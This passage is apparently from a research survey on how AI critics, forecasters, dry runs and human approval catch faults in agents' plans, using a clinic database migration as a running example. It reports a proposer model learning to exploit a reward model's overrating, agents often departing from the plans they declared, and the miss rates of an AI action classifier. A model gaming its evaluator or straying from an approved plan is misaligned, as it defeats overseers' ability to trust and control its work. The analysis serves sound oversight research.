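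The later scores are still opinions, though reviewers gave them after seeing the results. The ideas also came from an old model. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the best method its AI agents had developed for reducing deception in a language model outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. That result covers only the agents' best method, so it doesn't show how often one of their untested ideas would succeed.

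### Can anyone predict research results?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) compared models' forecasts with measured results. They took pairs of methods from published papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and recorded which method had won on most of the paper's tests. They then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and let it search older papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, this system picked the winner 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 without the training scored 51.9%, even with the same search, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did about as badly.

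A model that answered at random each time would score 25%, not 50%, because the researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Comparing the untrained models' scores with 50% makes them look like guessing, which slightly understates how well they did.

Twenty-five researchers judged 45 difficult pairs in topics they knew, with five people to a pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the most accurate person for each topic, chosen with hindsight, raised the experts' accuracy to 60.0%. The experts didn't agree much with each other. They matched the majority on their pair 75% of the time, compared with 69% if all five had tossed coins. With 45 pairs and an average of nine minutes per judgement, the study can't show how well experts would do with more time,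 but it gives little reason to treat a quick expert opinion as the truth.

Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 comparisons, unpublished at the time, from the projects in the study by Si and colleagues. For each one, the system predicted whether a new idea had beaten an established method. It got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. Always predicting that the established method had won might also do well here if most new ideas fail.

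Training on past results seems to matter more than model size. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on leaderboard results matched or beat much larger ones at a similar task. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, Qwen models without such training improved little beyond 30 billion parameters, even at a trillion.

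### Expert opinion as the standard

Carrying out a research proposal is expensive, so some benchmarks compare a model's judgement with that of experts instead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on a score, and the benchmark kept only labels they reported strong confidence in. This left 92 pairs, on which humans agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time.

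Nobody carried out the proposals in *TASTE* to see which was better, so a model that disagrees with the researchers could be right. The experts in the study by Wen and colleagues picked the winning method less than half the time, and discussion can lead people to agree on a wrong answer. *TASTE* therefore tests whether a model shares experienced researchers' preferences, which could still be useful to a laboratory that wants a model to sort proposals the way its staff would.

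*IdeaTaste* (2026) also measures expected success rather than actual results. In a blinded review, experts rated AI research proposals and papers by people working in the same fields. The AI proposals scored furthest below the human papers on expected success and came closest to them on presentation. This fits Si and colleagues' finding that AI ideas read better than they turned out.

### Calibration

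A forecaster is well calibrated if plans it gives a 70% chance of success succeed about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts and their results. Zheng and colleagues report that their model was right more often when it was more confident, and *MLE-World* shows the same trend for its predictions of errors, output and scores.

If a model's accuracy rises with its confidence, that is enough to decide which predictions to trust first, but it is weaker than calibration. Suppose a model is right 55% of the time when it reports 80% confidence and 70% of the time when it reports 95%. Anyone who took those confidence levels literally would trust it far too much. MLE-World avoided this problem by choosing its thresholds in trial runs, so the thresholds didn't have to be true probabilities to work.

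A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which plans to stop. If 20 out of 200 plans are faulty, a forecaster that gives every plan a 90% chance of success is exactly right on average, but its forecasts don't separate the 20 faulty plans from the rest. A useful forecaster must also give faulty plans lower chances of success than sound ones.

### Which plans get carried out

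Outside an experiment, people usually carry out only the plans that pass a check, so they rarely learn whether the rejected plans would have worked. For example, a check might reject 42 of 200 plans, of which 15 are faulty and 27 are sound. If 5 of the other 158 fail when carried out, the check appears to be about 97% reliable. Its users can't calculate its false-alarm rate because they don't know that 27 of the rejected plans were sound.

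The remedy is to carry out a random sample of the rejected plans somewhere safe. Si and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning ideas at random, regardless of their early scores. The gate in *MLE-World* still has the problem because it never runs a program that the model predicts will time out, so the agent gets no evidence when that prediction is wrong.

Selection causes more trouble when the planner is trained to get good forecasts. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are trained, with a reward that depended on the improvement GPT-6-Sol predicted. Early on, GPT-6-Sol ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time, but by the end this had fallen to 37%, which is worse than guessing. The proposer had learned to make the kinds of proposal that GPT-6-Sol overrated. For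 one family of models, GPT-6-Sol predicted a gain from a change that did harm in a real run, and proposals of this kind grew from 30% to 79% of the total for that family.

Lin and colleagues largely prevented this by periodically running the proposals that GPT-6-Sol rated highest and giving it the results. Its accuracy at the end was 61%. When they ran randomly chosen proposals instead, with the same budget, the resulting proposer's suggestions gave about a third less real improvement. Running highly rated plans is therefore best for correcting a forecaster's tendency to overrate certain plans, while running a random sample is better for measuring how often it is wrong, so doing both requires two sets of runs.

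### Ranking plans and finding the fault

In most of these studies, forecasters judge which of two plans is better, but the clinic needs to know what is wrong with the one it has. Suppose it has a second plan that also copies over any bookings made during the move, and both plans use the "test" credentials at step 3. A good forecaster would correctly rank the second plan higher, but that wouldn't show it is safe, because either plan could empty the live tables.

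The comparisons by Zheng and colleagues could not test this, because the researchers removed crashed programs before making their pairs. The system by Wen and colleagues illustrates the problem differently, because its more accurate version gives only a verdict. That version reached 77% accuracy, compared with 48% for a version trained to write out its reasoning first. Its verdict can help someone decide which idea to try first, but it doesn't identify anything they could fix.

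A model also needs a sensible threshold for rejecting a plan, and ranking plans doesn't test this. *SoundnessBench* (2026) has models judge research proposals one at a time and scores their answers against expert judgements. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, caught 5.4% of the unsound proposals and passed all the sound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised the share caught to 55.6%, but the model failed to recognise 25.6% of the sound proposals as sound.

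MLE-World comes closest to finding faults and checking them against reality, because it predicts the error message as well as the score. These predictions helped the agent repair its work. When the agent combined four candidate programs into a new one, the result reached the 20.6th percentile on average if it could see the predicted output, and the 14.0th if it saw only the code. But the method can only reveal faults that appear in the output. At step 3 of the clinic's plan, the database would return a message confirming that the tables had been emptied, as the agent intended. Even a perfect prediction of that message wouldn't show that these were the live tables.

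## Experiments that vary the length of the plan

To measure the effect of a plan's length, an experimenter has to change the number of steps and keep everything else the same. A plan to move a hospital's database would be longer than the clinic's, but it would also involve more servers, more staff and stricter rules. If a critic missed more faults in the hospital's plan, those differences might be the reason. An experimenter could instead insert ninety harmless steps between the clinic's rehearsal and its export, involving the same two servers, and see whether a critic still questions the "test" credentials.

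Few experiments vary only the length of the plan. Sarrof and colleagues came close by holding the number of objects fixed, and their networks still did worse on long plans with redundant actions. Bohnet and colleagues found smaller gains from self-critique on harder logistics problems, but those problems also had more cities and packages, so length may not be the cause.

Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, show how much a model's success depends on the type of task. They tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on problems from five planning puzzles. The models did fairly well at stacking blocks and running elevators, but all of them struggled with a robot bartender, which has to clean and empty each glass before filling it. A test that compared short block-stacking plans with long bartending plans would therefore confuse the effect of plan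 length with the effect of task type. Poor planning can also make plans longer. One of the nine models, o3-mini, tended to write longer plans than the problems needed.

### How long agents' tasks have become

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. In early 2025, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers (2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. They found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth may have sped up in 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable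 Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and shows some capabilities still improving exponentially.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

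The time a task takes a person isn't an even scale of its difficulty for a model either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time.

Plans still need checking when a model has a long horizon, because the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. If its risk of failure were the same in every hour, a model with a 20-hour horizon, for example, would reach 90% success only on tasks of up to about three hours. The horizon also measures how well a model does tasks rather than how well it judges them. According to Newsroom America, METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring arguments is probably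 more like reviewing a plan than writing code is.

### One step compared with a whole procedure

Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, tested how well three language models predict what happens on websites and in desktop programs. They used three tests:

- **Next state:** the model sees the current screen and an action, then chooses the real next screen from two similar ones.
- **Progress:** the model sees parts of two attempts at the same task and chooses the more promising one.
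- **Whole procedure:** the model writes a complete plan, and a judge model compares it with a tutorial for that software.

| Test | Cases | Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 100 | 77% | 81% | 86% |
| Progress | 98 | 84% | 86% | 87% |
| Whole procedure | 40 | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| Whole procedure, with retrieved tutorials | 40 | 90% | 85% | 95% |

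Mei and colleagues conclude that the models' accuracy drops sharply on long plans. The results are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the tests differ in more than length. Guessing would score 50% on either of the two-way choices but would almost never produce a correct procedure. Some decline is also inevitable, because a model that gets each step right 86% of the time will get three in a row right only 64% of the time.

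The tutorials cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures from 14 to 2 out of 40, so most of the failures probably came from not knowing the software rather than from losing track of a long sequence. For example, one agent had to copy a screenshot to the cursor's position in a document. It lost the position and got stuck without a tutorial, but with one it used the "Insert Image" command, which leaves the cursor where it is.

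However, the judge graded the plans against the same kind of tutorials that the models received, so a model could score well by copying. The gains were smaller when agents carried out real tasks. On 87 desktop tasks, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 28.5% of the time unaided, 27.8% with tutorials alone, 31.2% with an earlier simulation method and 38.5% with R-WoM, which combines tutorials and simulation. R-WoM also changes how the agent compares the simulated outcomes, so the tutorials may not account for all of the improvement.

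Mei and colleagues also varied plan length directly by having agents simulate one to four steps ahead before each action. Success stopped improving after two steps and then tended to fall when agents had no tutorials, but it peaked at about three steps when they did. The tutorials therefore made roughly one more step of simulation useful, a much more modest result than the jump from 65% to 95%.

For the clinic, a manual would settle whether the compression option exists, but no manual says where this clinic's "test" credentials lead.

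### When simulation errors grow

A simulator that predicts several steps uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) gives a theorem about how the errors add up. Let ε be the largest error that a single prediction can introduce, and let L be the most by which one step can multiply an error that is already there. If e is the error after some number of steps, the error one step later is at most Le + ε. After k steps the total is therefore at most

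ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

The table shows this limit for ε = 1.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 16 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 30 | 164 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | about 138,000 |

These are worst cases, and the theorem assumes that the distance between states can be measured, which isn't true for many facts about a database. Still, it explains why the number of steps alone poorly predicts a simulation's accuracy. If a simulator overestimates the new server's free space by 10 GB, copying a file leaves the error at 10 GB. Reformatting the disk would make any error about its old files irrelevant. But an error about the "test" credentials spreads, first to the live tables, then to the export file and finally to the new database.

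Simulators of physical motion show the same variety. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), one of the four models, MoSim, was fairly accurate over short periods, but its error then grew exponentially. The other three had flatter error curves, possibly because they gradually lost information about the starting state and relied instead on general patterns of how objects move. A flat curve is therefore not always a good sign. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

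Text-based simulators seem to drift more slowly. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) compares ordinary language models, which write from left to right, with models that fill in a text in any order. The table shows what share of checks on the simulated state each type passed.

| Type of simulator | First 5 steps | After step 25 |
|---|---|---|
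| Fills in text in any order | 96.8% | 91.7% |
| Writes from left to right | 96.1% | 89.4% |

The failure rate more than doubled for both types. Only long runs have a 26th step, though, so the later figures may also come from harder tasks.

*From Word to World* (2025) measures how often a sequence of actions that succeeds in the simulator also succeeds in the real environment, which is what matters most for checking plans. With a trained simulator, the consistency between the two was 91% to 96% in three structured text environments. In an open-ended environment, it was only 56% for a GPT-4o agent but rose to nearly 100% when the simulation started from real search results. The number of steps mattered less here than whether the simulator started from real information, which also fits the improvement from tutorials in R-WoM.

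Physical tasks may be harder. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a test of reasoning about several physical actions in a row, on which leading models did little better than chance while people remained highly accurate.

### Finding the faulty step in a long record

Critics face a related problem, because a longer text has more places where a fault could be. The best measurements come from records of agents that have already failed. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) asked models to find the critical step in such records, meaning the earliest step where a correct action could have led to success. The models were told that the agent had failed, but not what the right result was.

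Existing methods found the exact step 35% to 50% of the time on short records, but less than 15% of the time on the longest ones. TrajDebug, the researchers' own method, stayed above 20%. The next table compares TrajDebug with a plain prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of seven models tested that way.

| Source of the records | Average steps | Gemini 3.1 Pro | TrajDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhoAndWhen, algorithm-generated | 9 | 46.8% | 48.4% |
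| GAIA | 29 | 30.6% | 38.8% |
| τ²-bench | 29 | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| WhoAndWhen, hand-crafted | 52 | 20.7% | 22.4% |
| WebShop | 52 | 32.0% | 26.0% |
| ALFWorld | 60 | 19.0% | 26.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 120 | 17.4% | 24.4% |

Accuracy generally falls as the records get longer, but length isn't the only cause. Gemini's accuracy was 22 percentage points higher on τ²-bench than on GAIA, although their records have the same average length. τ²-bench was also Gemini's best result, even though its records are more than three times as long as the shortest ones.

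Naming the exact step also becomes harder as records get longer, because there are more steps to choose from. A random guess would be right about one time in nine on the shortest records and one time in 120 on the longest. Compared with guessing, Gemini therefore did better on the long software records than on the short ones. But it still named the wrong step more than four times in five, so this advantage is of little use to someone who has to fix the fault.

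Two other details make the decline hard to interpret. Annotators agreed less about the long software records than about τ²-bench, so the reference answers for the software records may be less reliable. The plain prompts also used what Qi and colleagues call a "hard-truncation strategy", which suggests that the models didn't always receive the whole record. Replacing TrajDebug's summaries with the same strategy lowered its accuracy on τ²-bench from 52.8% to 20.0%, so some of the decline with length may come from missing text.

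Longer records also contain more errors that don't matter. In a sample of 50 failed runs, annotators found an average of 7.6 errors per run, only one of which was critical. The agents later repaired 62% of the others. A critic that reads a plan in advance can't tell which errors the agent will repair, so on a long plan it may list so many that the serious one is easy to overlook.

Qi and colleagues gave an agent a diagnosis of each failed run and let it try again. Diagnoses from a plain prompt raised average success from 78.1% to 87.3%. TrajDebug located the fault more precisely, but its diagnoses raised success only slightly further, to 88.9%.

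### Checking one step at a time

A critic can avoid searching a long text by checking each step against a written account of the current state, as in the three-part procedure that Bohnet and colleagues used. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence that this structure helps. Models were better at finding the first error in their own reasoning when it was written as separate steps than when it was continuous text. Smaller models more often pointed to a step after the first error. The reference answers came from three Claude models, so the results partly measure agreement with those models.

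Checkers that review a plan's steps in order often identify an error too late. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) explains that a wrong step can look reasonable until its consequences appear later, so the first step a checker rejects may not be the one that caused the problem. At the clinic, a critic might first object at step 7, because the file holds only fifty appointments, but changing step 7 would do nothing about the emptied tables. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged 81.6% of agents' steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases.

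The critic's workload depends on how much it rereads at each check. If it starts from the beginning for every step of a 100-step plan, it reads 5,050 steps in total. If it reads only the next step and a summary of the current state, it reads 100 steps and 100 summaries, but a mistake in one summary carries over to every later check. *PatchWorld* (2026), which tests simulators written as programs, describes the same trade-off. Small errors can accumulate over several predictions unless the program corrects them against a lasting record of its estimate of the environment's state.

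As a compromise, TrajDebug shows the checker the current step in full, a medium-length summary of the previous two steps, and a brief summary of everything earlier. Accuracy dropped sharply without these summaries, which suggests that a good account of the past is worth the extra processing, at least for records of completed work.

### Splitting a plan into parts

Splitting the plan goes further, because the critic reads each part separately. Each part needs a list of the conditions that must hold when it starts and a list of those it guarantees when it ends. Without these lists, the critic will miss faults that arise between parts.

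Suppose the clinic's new server has 100 GB of free space. The unpacked file takes up 60 GB and the loaded tables another 50 GB. A critic that checks the copying part passes it because 60 GB fits into 100 GB, and one that checks the loading part passes it because 50 GB fits too, but the whole plan needs 110 GB. If the loading part had included a requirement for 50 GB free at the start, someone could have compared this with the 40 GB left after unpacking.

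The value of splitting a plan depends on how many of its faults lie within a single part. As an invented example, suppose that a plan of 100 steps has ten faults, and that a critic finds 40% of the faults when it reads the whole plan but 80% when it reads ten steps at a time.

| Faults within one part | Faults between parts | Found by reading the whole plan | Found by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
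| 8 | 2 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 2.4 |

Splitting a plan without stating conditions finds more faults only if more than half of the faults each lie within a single part. Stating the conditions increases the number found. If it made four of the seven faults in the last row visible to the critic, and the critic found 80% of those four, the total found would rise from 2.4 to 5.6.

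Some conditions must hold across many parts of the plan. For example, the old database must contain every appointment from the start of the move until the clinic wipes the server at step 10. If the plan states this only at the boundary before the export, nothing will prompt a critic to check it again before the wipe. People who write boundary conditions can also leave out the phone desk as easily as the plan's author did.

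### Planning only a short way ahead

An agent can also keep its plans short by planning a few steps, carrying them out, looking at the result and planning again. This suits models that are better at predicting the next few actions than at writing a whole plan, as Sun and colleagues found. Each real observation also corrects any simulation errors it contradicts, which is probably why real search results helped so much in *From Word to World*.

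However, a short plan misses distant consequences. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that events beyond the range of reliable prediction still affect a decision's outcome. If the clinic's agent looked three steps ahead from step 7, it would see the wipe at step 10 but not the slow server on Monday morning. A short horizon is reasonable while the agent can still undo its actions. Before an irreversible step, it needs to look far enough ahead to see any damage that might appear, even though its most distant predictions are the least reliable.

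Repeated simulation can also greatly increase the number of tokens an agent reads. In Mei and colleagues' tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an unaided agent read 32 million tokens, compared with 226 million using the earlier simulation method and 76 million using R-WoM. Another version of R-WoM simulated only when the agent was unsure what to do next and its options differed substantially. It read 35 million tokens and succeeded on 37.8% of tasks, compared with 39.1% for the full version and 29.4% for the unaided agent.

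This is a large reduction, but it depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty. An agent that is confident the "test" credentials are safe would skip the simulation at step 3. For latent failures, it would be safer to choose which steps to simulate by how much harm they could do.

### Methods without measurements by length

Nobody seems to have measured how well premortems, devil's advocates or rival plans work as plans grow longer. Premortems may remain fairly effective because they start from an imagined failure, but this is a guess.

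There also appear to be no experiments on dry runs or staged rollouts that vary only the number of steps in the plan. Dry runs should become less informative as plans get longer, because more of the later steps depend on changes that the dry run didn't make. In a staged rollout, a longer plan may need a longer trial before any damage shows.

Most of the evidence, even for AI critics, comes from puzzles or records of completed runs, not from ordinary written plans. The experiment with ninety harmless steps would be easy to run on an AI critic, which can read the clinic's plan at ten lengths without remembering the previous version. People would remember the faults after one premortem, so each length would need a new set of teams.

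## Dry runs, human approval and staged rollouts in working systems

Engineers who run servers were checking changes long before AI agents proposed any. A tool shows what the change would do, a colleague approves it, and the change goes to a few machines or users first. Changes proposed by AI agents now go through the same routine, and companies have begun to report how well parts of it work.

### What a dry run reads and compares

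Terraform is a program that sets up servers, disks, networks and databases from a written description of what should exist. Engineers call such descriptions infrastructure as code. Suppose the clinic rents its servers from a cloud company, and the agent adds the new server and its disk to the clinic's description. The command `terraform plan` then does a dry run.

1. It reads the description and a state file, which records everything Terraform has created so far.
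2. It asks the cloud company for the current settings of each recorded item, in case somebody has changed one by hand.
3. It compares these settings with the description and works out what to create, change or delete, and in which order.
4. It prints each difference, followed by a count of the items to add, change and destroy.

The comparison can reveal dangers that are hard to see in the description. For example, the agent might change one word to give the old database a clearer name. If the cloud company can't rename that type of database, Terraform has to delete it and create an empty one. The report marks this as a replacement and counts one item to destroy. A critic that reads only the description would have to know the naming rule to see the problem.

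Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines, has a server-side dry run that uses more of the real system. The engineer's tool sends the actual request to the Kubernetes server, with a flag that prevents the server from saving anything. The server checks whether the sender has permission, fills in default settings, applies the organisation's own rules and checks that the result is well formed. It then returns the object it would have saved, which the tool can compare with the object now in use.

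A Kubernetes dry run skips everything that normally happens after a request is saved, including choosing a machine, downloading the program and starting it. A request with a misspelled program name can therefore pass the dry run and fail soon after the real change.

### What a dry run leaves out

A dry run can't show values that don't exist yet. The clinic's new server gets its network address only when the cloud company creates it, so `terraform plan` prints "known after apply" in place of the address. Any setting that depends on the address is unknown too. Unknown values can cause false alarms in programs that check the plan. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) had to correct an earlier benchmark that wrongly failed some configurations for this reason.

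Conditions can also change between the check and the execution. A disk that had enough space during a dry run at noon may be full when the agent makes the change that night. Terraform can save a plan to a file and later carry out exactly that plan, and it rejects the plan if its state file has changed in the meantime. It can still miss a change that was never recorded in the state file, such as one that a technician made by hand on the cloud company's website.

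A dry run covers only what the tool manages. Terraform can report that it will replace the machine that runs the reminder service, but not that the service will then text patients a second time. Some organisations connect their own programs to the Kubernetes server to check or modify each request. If one of these programs declares effects on other systems that it can't suppress during a dry run, the server rejects the dry run, which protects those systems but leaves the engineer without a report.

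A dry run also doesn't show how the system will behave under load, because nothing is running. A server with half the memory it needs for Monday morning's traffic looks normal in the report. Terraform may also need only read permission during the dry run, so a missing permission to create resources may not show up until the first real step.

### AI-written code that passes the check

Jouini had three models write Terraform configurations for 186 tasks on Amazon's cloud, then put each configuration through three checks in turn. The first was `terraform validate`, which looks for errors without contacting the cloud provider. The second was `terraform plan`, and the third was a set of rules for what the task required.

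| Model | Passed `validate` | Also passed `plan` | Also met the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 158 | 144 | 116 |
| GPT-4o | 110 | 95 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 42 | 35 | 26 |

The first check, `terraform validate`, caught more faulty code than any later check for two of the three models. For GPT-5.4, the last check caught just as much. `terraform validate` can find more than spelling mistakes. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) describes a circular dependency it reported in GPT-5.4's code, where an encryption key and a log each needed the other to exist first.

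Of GPT-5.4's 144 descriptions that passed the dry run, 28 (19%) didn't meet the requirements. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) illustrates such errors with 12 cases in which AI-written code left out a necessary item and 6 in which the items were right but their settings were wrong. Omissions are easy to overlook in a dry-run report because it lists only what will change.

Many of the requirements were hidden from the models too. In a later experiment, Jouini let GPT-4o look up documentation and gave it up to three more attempts, with the error messages from each check. Fourteen of its descriptions still passed the dry run and broke the rules. When the prompt included the rules, only three did. Most of these failures therefore came from missing information, not from a lack of skill. (It also seems a little harsh to mark a model down for requirements it had never seen.)

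After the extra attempts, the number of GPT-4o's descriptions that failed one of the first two checks fell from 46 to 15, while the number that failed the last rose from 9 to 14. If an agent keeps trying until the dry run passes, any fault left in its plan is one that the dry run didn't detect, so repeating the dry run under the same conditions would reveal almost nothing new.

Jouini didn't deploy any of the code. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six models from 2024 and early 2025 write templates for CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform, and deployed the templates that passed a syntax checker. Of those, 42.7% failed to deploy.

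The most common error was a blank where a value should be, such as the name of an existing network or login key. The models seem to have generated templates for users who already had these things. A working company often would, but the researchers deployed everything in an empty account, which had none of them. Published templates had similar problems. When Zhang and colleagues collected templates from Amazon's documentation and public code repositories, 465 passed the syntax checker and only 200 passed deployment testing.

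A dry run is a stronger test than a syntax check. `terraform plan` would probably have caught many of the blanks, because it needs a value for every required setting. But nobody seems to have deployed AI-written code that had passed `terraform plan` and counted the failures, so how often a dry run misses faults is unknown. Zhang and colleagues avoided Terraform partly because it doesn't undo a failed deployment, which can leave some of the new items in place.

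### People who approve every step

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. The company describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

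A high approval rate proves little by itself, because a careful reviewer will also approve 97% of commands if 97% are safe. The August announcement has better evidence, from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

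In auto mode, a classifier (here, a model that decides whether to allow each action) makes most of these decisions instead. It blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. The comparison probably overstates the classifier's advantage, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the results to support making auto mode the default. The testers' decline during a session is more convincing, because these objections apply equally to early and late requests.

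The classifier did worse on real work. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted and raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

That version of the classifier read the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the results of the commands. Anthropic removed the results because they might contain text designed to manipulate the agent. As a result, if the clinic's agent logged in with the "test" credentials and got back a list of real patients, the classifier wouldn't see the list. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

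People seem to pay more attention to whole plans than to single actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take one action. But a user may reject a plan just to change one step, and the 39% figure doesn't show whether users reject the plans that would fail.

### Telling sound plans from faulty ones

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this more directly. In the study, 248 people supervised an agent, based on the older model GPT-3.5, as it did six everyday tasks in a simulation. Three of its plans were good and three had flaws. The table shows results for the 63 participants who could neither edit the plans nor intervene later. They reported whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

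| Task | Plan's rating (out of 5) | Participants who distrusted it | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 11% | 0% |
| Credit card repayment | 3 | 21% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | 3 | 10% | 44% |
| Two alarms | 5 | 6% | 95% |
| Return flights | 5 | 13% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 19% | 6% |

These participants distrusted about 14% of the flawed plans and 13% of the good ones, so their trust in a plan was almost unrelated to whether it had flaws.

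The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent turned each main step into a single action, so one exchange never happened. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet 89% of the participants trusted the plan. Trusting the repayment plan wasn't much of a mistake, because it usually worked despite its flaws. The plan for the trip to Japan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

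Letting people edit the plans raised success on the currency task only from zero to between 10% and 13%. People also damaged plans that had been fine, and success on the alarm task fell from about 92% to 78%. Having people approve each action during the work raised success on the Japan trip task from about 5% to 22%, because they could reject the wrong itinerary.

The participants were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, so the clinic's database administrator would probably do better with the clinic's plan than they did with theirs. But the administrator would still need to know what the plan depends on.

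### Plans that show their assumptions

For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review plans from coding agents. Six skimmed the plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply approved them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to inspect the result. One had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line.

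This is partly reasonable, because inspecting the result works well when a change is easy to undo, as it often is in programming. It would work badly for the clinic, whose agent might have wiped the old server before anyone looked.

Even careful reading would not have been enough in some cases. One practitioner described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction that another team had recorded deep in its own wiki. A second said that some constraints exist only "in someone's head". The plans looked finished, and nothing in them showed that the agent had never seen this information.

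Felder and colleagues designed a tool called Waypoint to make such gaps visible. The agent has to list what it inspected and what it couldn't reach. It also marks each important assumption as something it saw in the code, something it took from a named source, something a later step will test, or a bare assertion. Before showing the plan, it rereads the draft for unstated assumptions. At the clinic, the agent would mark the claim that the "test" credentials lead to the test system as a bare assertion and note what happens if it is false, but only if it realised it was assuming this.

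Sixteen developers then planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18 minutes with Waypoint and 8 without it. Developers asked for tests or evidence 20 times with Waypoint and 6 times without it, and corrected or added required behaviour 15 times with it and 7 times without. They also felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions with Waypoint.

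We can't tell from the study whether developers judged the assumptions correctly, because the researchers didn't plant any false ones. Agents later carried out all 32 plans, and every result passed the tests for the requested features, as did all 16 results from agents that had no plan. Developers were more willing to let the agent proceed after using Waypoint, but a short quiz found no significant difference in how well they understood the code and the plan. Their extra confidence may have been justified, but the experiment had no faulty plans to test it on.

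### Whether the agent follows the plan

Approving a plan protects the clinic only if the agent then follows it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents write a plan and then work through the task with the plan in their prompt. A program compared the plan with the agent's actions and counted the plan as followed if every step it could check appeared in the right order, even with other actions in between.

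Agents followed between 12% and 68% of plans, depending on the model and type of task. The next table shows how this share changed with length for Qwen3.6-35B, one of the three models.

| Type of task | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Websites (Mind2Web) | 32% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Websites (WebArena) | 59% | 40% | 18% | 5% |
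| Software bugs (SWE-bench) | 22% | 14% | 6% | 4% |

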